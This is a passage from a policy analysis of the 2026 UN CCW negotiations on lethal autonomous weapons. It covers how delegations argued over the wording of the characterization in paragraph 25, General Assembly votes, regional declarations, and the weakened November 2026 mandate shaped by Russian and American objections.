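Russia argued that the main sentence had to mention death because the GGE's mandate concerned *lethal* autonomous weapons. It proposed "causing death to a person". Its delegate said the text would otherwise also cover cases in which a weapon had damaged only infrastructure. The United States had also asked for lethality in the main sentence and suggested "with lethal force", which India, Israel and South Korea backed.

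Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon took off a civilian's leg without killing her. Austria objected that humanitarian law has no category of lethal weapons, and Brazil suggested "physical force" instead of "lethal". Norway and Pakistan pointed out that if classification depended on whether a weapon killed someone, nobody could classify it until after it had fired.

In den Bosch said that he needed "with lethal force" to get consensus, and that sub-paragraph (b) protected the other side. Under (b), a system still meets the characterization even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects. He treated the two provisions as a package, and several delegations warned that they would not accept one without the other.

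The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's preferred language about lethal consequences than to the American wording. By itself it would have the defect that Norway described. But "is capable of" comes before it and (b) comes after it, so the phrase covers weapons that could kill, whether or not they do. A weapon that can destroy a truck can usually kill the driver. The phrase therefore probably excludes little apart from jammers and similar devices, so the states that wanted a broad text lost very little when Russia got death into the main sentence.

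### Who picks the target

Under the first sentence of (a), a system stays within the characterization even if people have determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Without this sentence, almost every weapon would fall outside the characterization, because somebody always programs a weapon to look for something. China asked the chair, In den Bosch, to delete the sentence, saying it was vague and might include ordinary missiles. The United States objected only to "characteristics thereof", which it found unclear and redundant. In den Bosch refused to remove either sentence of (a).

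The second sentence, which Norway said was new in the June draft, excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Some governments wanted this sentence to keep out uncontroversial weapons, such as missiles that guide themselves after launch. Pakistan saw a difficulty because armies usually identify groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks" counts as a group, the second sentence cancels the first.

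The chair, In den Bosch, settled on the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC and about half a dozen states asked for "group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to choose each object. Russia rejected that word order. In den Bosch kept his wording and explained it in the understandings he recorded on the last day. Under these, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category or class does not count if the system decides which objects within it to attack.

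Suppose soldiers watch six tanks leave a village and immediately fire a missile at them, and the missile's software uses its sensors to select which one to hit. Paragraph 25 doesn't apply, because people determined the group. If the soldiers instead send a munition to circle over a valley and attack any tank of that model, paragraph 25 applies, because they have specified only a class, and the munition identifies which objects belong to it and selects which one to strike. This is true even if the munition has the same sensors and warhead as the missile and hits one of the same six tanks. The Pentagon drew nearly the same line in 2023, when it explained what it meant by a "specific target group".

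The two uses might involve the same model of missile. The main sentence depends on what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on how people use it. The missile may be capable of searching for any tank even when nobody has set it to do so, so a lawyer could argue that it is always a LAWS or that it is one only during certain attacks. The June wording supports the second reading, since it excludes a system "when" the personnel determine the target. That reading suits rules about using weapons, but it would be much less helpful for rules about making or selling them, because a manufacturer cannot know how the buyer will use the weapon.

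### How long a weapon may search

Ireland said that the second sentence created "a loophole", and its main concern was time. An operator may choose a legitimate target, but the longer the weapon searches and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's assessment becomes. Brazil gave the example of a munition that can be sent after a specific target and then loiter for hours or days. Brazil argued that this raises the same difficulties as an autonomous weapon, and proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

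In den Bosch proposed the phrase "and the moment of engagement". Britain replied that nobody knows the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or even a precision-guided weapon will strike. Singapore said the same of missiles and torpedoes. Türkiye explained that a weapon would now stay outside the characterization only if personnel determined both the target and the timing, so many existing weapons would fall within it. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

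India thought the whole question belonged with the rules, which already dealt with the duration and area of an operation. But those rules apply only to LAWS, so they would not cover a weapon that the second sentence excludes from that category, however long it searches. Existing humanitarian law would still constrain it. The chair's recorded understandings cover who must determine the targets, but not how long a weapon may look for them.

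### Whether the gaps matter

Sari calls the result "a mixed success" that "leaves key questions unresolved", and expects them to come back in any negotiations. The meaning of "select" is likely to be one of them. Heather Roff had already criticised the word in the American directive, and paragraph 25 classifies some cases without explaining what the word means. In ordinary English, the missile fired at six tanks selects one of them, but under the second sentence of (a), the soldiers' choice of the formation is enough to count as selection.

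Before the group adopted the text, Ireland's delegate said that trying to agree on an "exact watertight characterization" before negotiations was "futile" and that the precise language might not exist. Pakistan added that no arms control instrument in the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject. Neither country denied that the text had gaps, but both thought negotiators could deal with them later, as (c) allows. The history of cluster munitions supports this view to some extent.

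Norway accepted some "constructive ambiguity" but warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change", since states find it easier to narrow a text than to broaden it. Czechia worried that the characterization would be too broad, and didn't want it to include air defences or systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. But under the chair's understandings, a defensive purpose doesn't exclude a weapon that is capable of killing. A Phalanx gun therefore probably falls under paragraph 25 if it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, although that doesn't make it illegal.

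Some governments could accept such broad wording because they gave up little by doing so. On the last day, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 "is descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings" and that the elements created no new legal obligations. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

### What happened to the rules

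The group officially adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, but In den Bosch had stopped the clock that evening. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. By then the delegates had cut the rules considerably.

The 1 September draft still set out human control in some detail, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft called for a responsible chain of command and for limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks. Only a person could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and people had to be able to deactivate it. The final report still requires control and explains how people exercise it, but it uses the phrase "control and human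 judgment", where the 2025 discussions had used "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Britain preferred the final wording, arguing that only people exercise judgment, while states control their systems through various measures. Türkiye put on record that the wording sets no new standard and does not require constant direct control.

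The prohibitions were modest to begin with. Nigeria summarised the June draft as banning weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. Most or all of these are already illegal, and people had made the same complaint about China's 2018 proposal. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC had proposed such a ban in 2021.

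A paragraph dealing with manufacturing, among other things, was removed on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria regretted the removal. The final report also left out references to design and development, to ethics, and to making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In place of that list, it requires that people be able to understand the use of the weapons and their anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch said that Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but it still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

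Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", and blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. Most of what Austria and Human Rights Watch complained of losing was in the rules. Governments had finally agreed on how to describe the weapons, but they still disagreed widely about what to do about them. At the same meeting, Russia welcomed the report and said that its own position on new restrictions was unchanged.

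## Votes, regional declarations and the November 2026 mandate

Most governments that wanted a treaty called for binding rules without waiting for paragraph 25, while the GGE was still debating which weapons its discussions covered. They did so in regional declarations and in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution.

### The regional declarations

At a conference hosted by Costa Rica in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments issued the Belén communiqué, in which they called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations. They named autonomy in weapons systems as its subject, rather than a class of weapons, and so left negotiators to decide which weapons it would cover.

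The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration that September. According to *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, CARICOM members called for a binding instrument and stressed human control. They have also raised concerns about criminals and terrorists obtaining the weapons, and about the weapons' effect on policing and borders. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and much police work happens outside it, so these concerns raise a question of scope that the Geneva definitions hardly address.

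West African governments also called for a binding treaty in the Freetown communiqué of April 2024. None of the three groups required an agreed definition before negotiations could start. Most of these governments have few autonomous weapons that a treaty could restrict, so they risk less than Russia or the United States if its scope is unclear.

### Four votes in New York

Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023, with 43 co-sponsors, and has led a new one each year since. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly. Stop Killer Robots published the first three committee results in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).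 A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), gives the fourth.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | All states should be able to join talks in New York in 2025 |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The GGE should finish its elements, with a view to negotiations |
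| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | CCW parties should move to negotiating an instrument |

Support for the resolutions barely changed as their requests grew from a survey of opinions to a call for negotiations, but the opposition changed more. Russia voted against the resolutions from the start. In 2024 only Belarus and North Korea joined it, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), while China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among the states that abstained in the full Assembly. The United States neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. By October 2026 the United States and Israel had joined the three opponents, and China abstained again.

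A vote for one of these resolutions commits a government to fairly little, since the Assembly was only making requests of a body in which every party keeps its veto. By then, far fewer than 163 governments had said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text.

### What states told the Secretary-General

The 2023 resolution produced the best survey of how far governments agreed on a definition. UN Secretary-General António Guterres published their replies in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). The report summarises the views of 73 states, some replying in groups, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024).

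They agreed that no international definition existed. Several thought one would be useful, and that negotiators could agree on it while drafting specific prohibitions. Several said negotiations on a binding instrument could begin without an exact definition. Some used the ICRC's description.

They disagreed about what else the description should contain. Some wanted to keep "lethal" to refer to what a system can do, while others replied that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. They also disagreed about whether such a weapon must contain artificial intelligence. Several wanted to exclude certain air and missile defences because these are defensive and use "deterministic" software, which always produces the same response to the same input. Several also argued that nominal human input should not count as intervention. An operator who approves every target on a screen without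 checking any would presumably be an example.

Stop Killer Robots counted 58 replies from states and groups of states. Of these, 47 supported some kind of prohibition or regulation and 35 clearly supported a binding instrument. Only 12 mentioned the need to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of a treaty also differed on what it should cover. Cuba would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate "semi-autonomous weapons, including drones", including many weapons that other supporters did not propose to regulate. Austria would ban much the same two kinds of weapon as the ICRC and regulate the others.

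A Russian diplomat could fairly cite this as evidence that governments were asking for a treaty before they knew what it would cover. But the governments knew they disagreed, and many saw negotiations as the place to settle their differences.

### From 42 states to 98

In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to move to negotiations on the basis of the GGE's rolling text. By August 2026 more than 70 had done so, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Nearly all of this increase came before the characterization was final, when delegates had yet to argue over "functionally integrated" and the position of "lethal". An agreed description may have reassured some governments, but nearly all of these states declared themselves ready to negotiate without one.

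On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Britain did not join them. Halfway through the November review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These figures measure different commitments, so they can't be read as a single upward trend. By any of them, supporters were a large group but could not decide anything alone.

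### Russia and the United States after the agreement

At the preparatory meeting in September, a week after the GGE finished, the Russian delegate welcomed the agreed report and hoped the review conference would endorse it. He said Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions beyond existing law. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that LAWS have large advantages and could reduce the harm war does. He repeated that each state should choose its own form of human control. He wanted the GGE to receive a new mandate and remain "a forum for discussions", and thought taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

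He did not ask for a better definition. In 2018 Russia had said that the talks could hardly advance without a definition. Now that it had accepted a characterization, it objected instead that no new law was needed, as it had in 2021.

The American delegate was more enthusiastic about paragraph 25. She said that agreement on a characterization had "long eluded us", and praised the text for describing flexibly and clearly what distinguishes these weapons from others. She then listed unresolved questions, including how existing humanitarian law applies to LAWS and when a modified system needs a new legal review. She proposed a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups.

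Other delegates drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. Italy called the characterization broad enough for negotiators to refine later. Austria said another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues. Panama suggested that if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, they should cut the meetings to at most five days a year, because the group would only be repeating itself.

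The United States explained its position more fully in a working paper on 4 November. According to 日本時事新聞, American officials argued that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. They also held that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. They proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version due by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

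The point about revision is reasonable because treaties are slow to amend, and paragraph 25 allows for later changes since its drafters expected the weapons to change. But any government can ignore a non-binding text, which matters most for the governments the rules are meant to restrain.

### The November conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Three years earlier, he and the president of the ICRC had asked states to finish negotiating one by 2026.

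Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, proposed that the GGE negotiate a binding protocol. The group would meet for 15 days a year and present a draft to the CCW parties in 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft by the end of 2027, with 25 days of negotiations that year. They said negotiators should deal with the remaining disagreements, rather than have delegates discuss them again.

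Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the Peruvian proposal lost most of its content. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and the protocol with an "instrument or instruments". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and few people seemed to know what that was. Later versions described an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

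At about two on Saturday morning, the text still had the GGE negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer specified whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by half past three. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed part of this account, saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

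In Løvold's account, the delegates argued over whether to negotiate, whether the result would bind them and whether it would prohibit anything. None of the wording in the account concerned which weapons were autonomous.

The mandate they adopted on 21 November instructs the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. 日本時事新聞 reports the details from the final document. The conference endorsed the elements agreed in September, including the characterization, and the GGE will build the instrument from them. The group is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should implement them, and to consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW parties in 2028. That report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether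 the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the GGE now has to write the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are accurate, but the ICRC's concern seems weightier. The GGE also adopts its reports by consensus, so it can recommend a binding protocol in 2028 only if Russia and the United States don't block it.

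### Delay or a separate objection

Russia may have asked for a definition in order to delay. Delegates spent years on its demand, and when they agreed on a characterization, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". If uncertainty about scope had been the main obstacle, removing much of it should have softened Russia's position at least a little.

American policy offers some support for this view too. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a treaty amid "fundamental divergences in our understandings and purposes" would probably fail. The spokesperson said states should first clarify how existing law applies, and could then "responsibly develop" a treaty. Three years later, after a characterization had been agreed, the United States asked for five more years and a non-binding text. But a new administration had taken office by then, so the request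 may reflect a change of policy rather than a long-running tactic.

The other explanation is that scope and the need for new law were always separate objections. A government can sincerely believe both that nobody has properly described these weapons and that existing law is enough for them. A proper description would answer only the first objection. Governments friendlier to regulation had similar doubts. Canada told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it was unclear which gaps in the law a new treaty would fill. Australia wanted a shared understanding of how existing law applies before pursuing a new instrument. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that governments rarely express the finer points of their positions in the talks, which can make it falsely appear that the only choice is for or against a binding treaty.

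The second explanation fits Russia's statements better. Russia had openly rejected a binding instrument since at least 2021, which it would have had no reason to do if it were using the missing definition as an excuse. In September it could also have argued, correctly, that a provisional characterization fell short of the definition it had asked for in 2018, but it did not. Still, the two explanations are compatible, since a government can sincerely see no need for new law and also welcome the delay. The record does not show Russia's motive, but it does make it unlikely that a more precise definition would have won Russia's agreement to negotiate in November.

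### Leaving the military powers out

Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the obvious place, since it decides by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the treaty's negotiating conference. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that supporters could probably start a similar process, although many of those governments voted only for negotiations inside the CCW.

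But a treaty binds only the states that join it. If Russia, the United States, Israel and China stayed out, it would not restrain several of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without Japan's neighbours would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of North Korea, Russia or China. Japan and South Korea stressed in September that the major powers should take part.

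The CCW would not entirely solve this problem, because its protocols also bind only the states that accept them. By May 2026, 111 of its 128 members had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia could let the GGE adopt a strong protocol and then decline to join it. But the CCW offers a chance that the military powers will help write rules they can accept, and they have already accepted its description of the weapons.

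Negotiators outside the CCW could start from the same description and change it. They might set a search time beyond which a weapon counts as autonomous, or add the ban on targeting people that the ICRC has sought since 2021. Each change would probably make the treaty more useful to its members but less attractive to other governments. Supporters of a treaty would also have to agree on where to negotiate it, because South Africa, which wanted a clear negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW.
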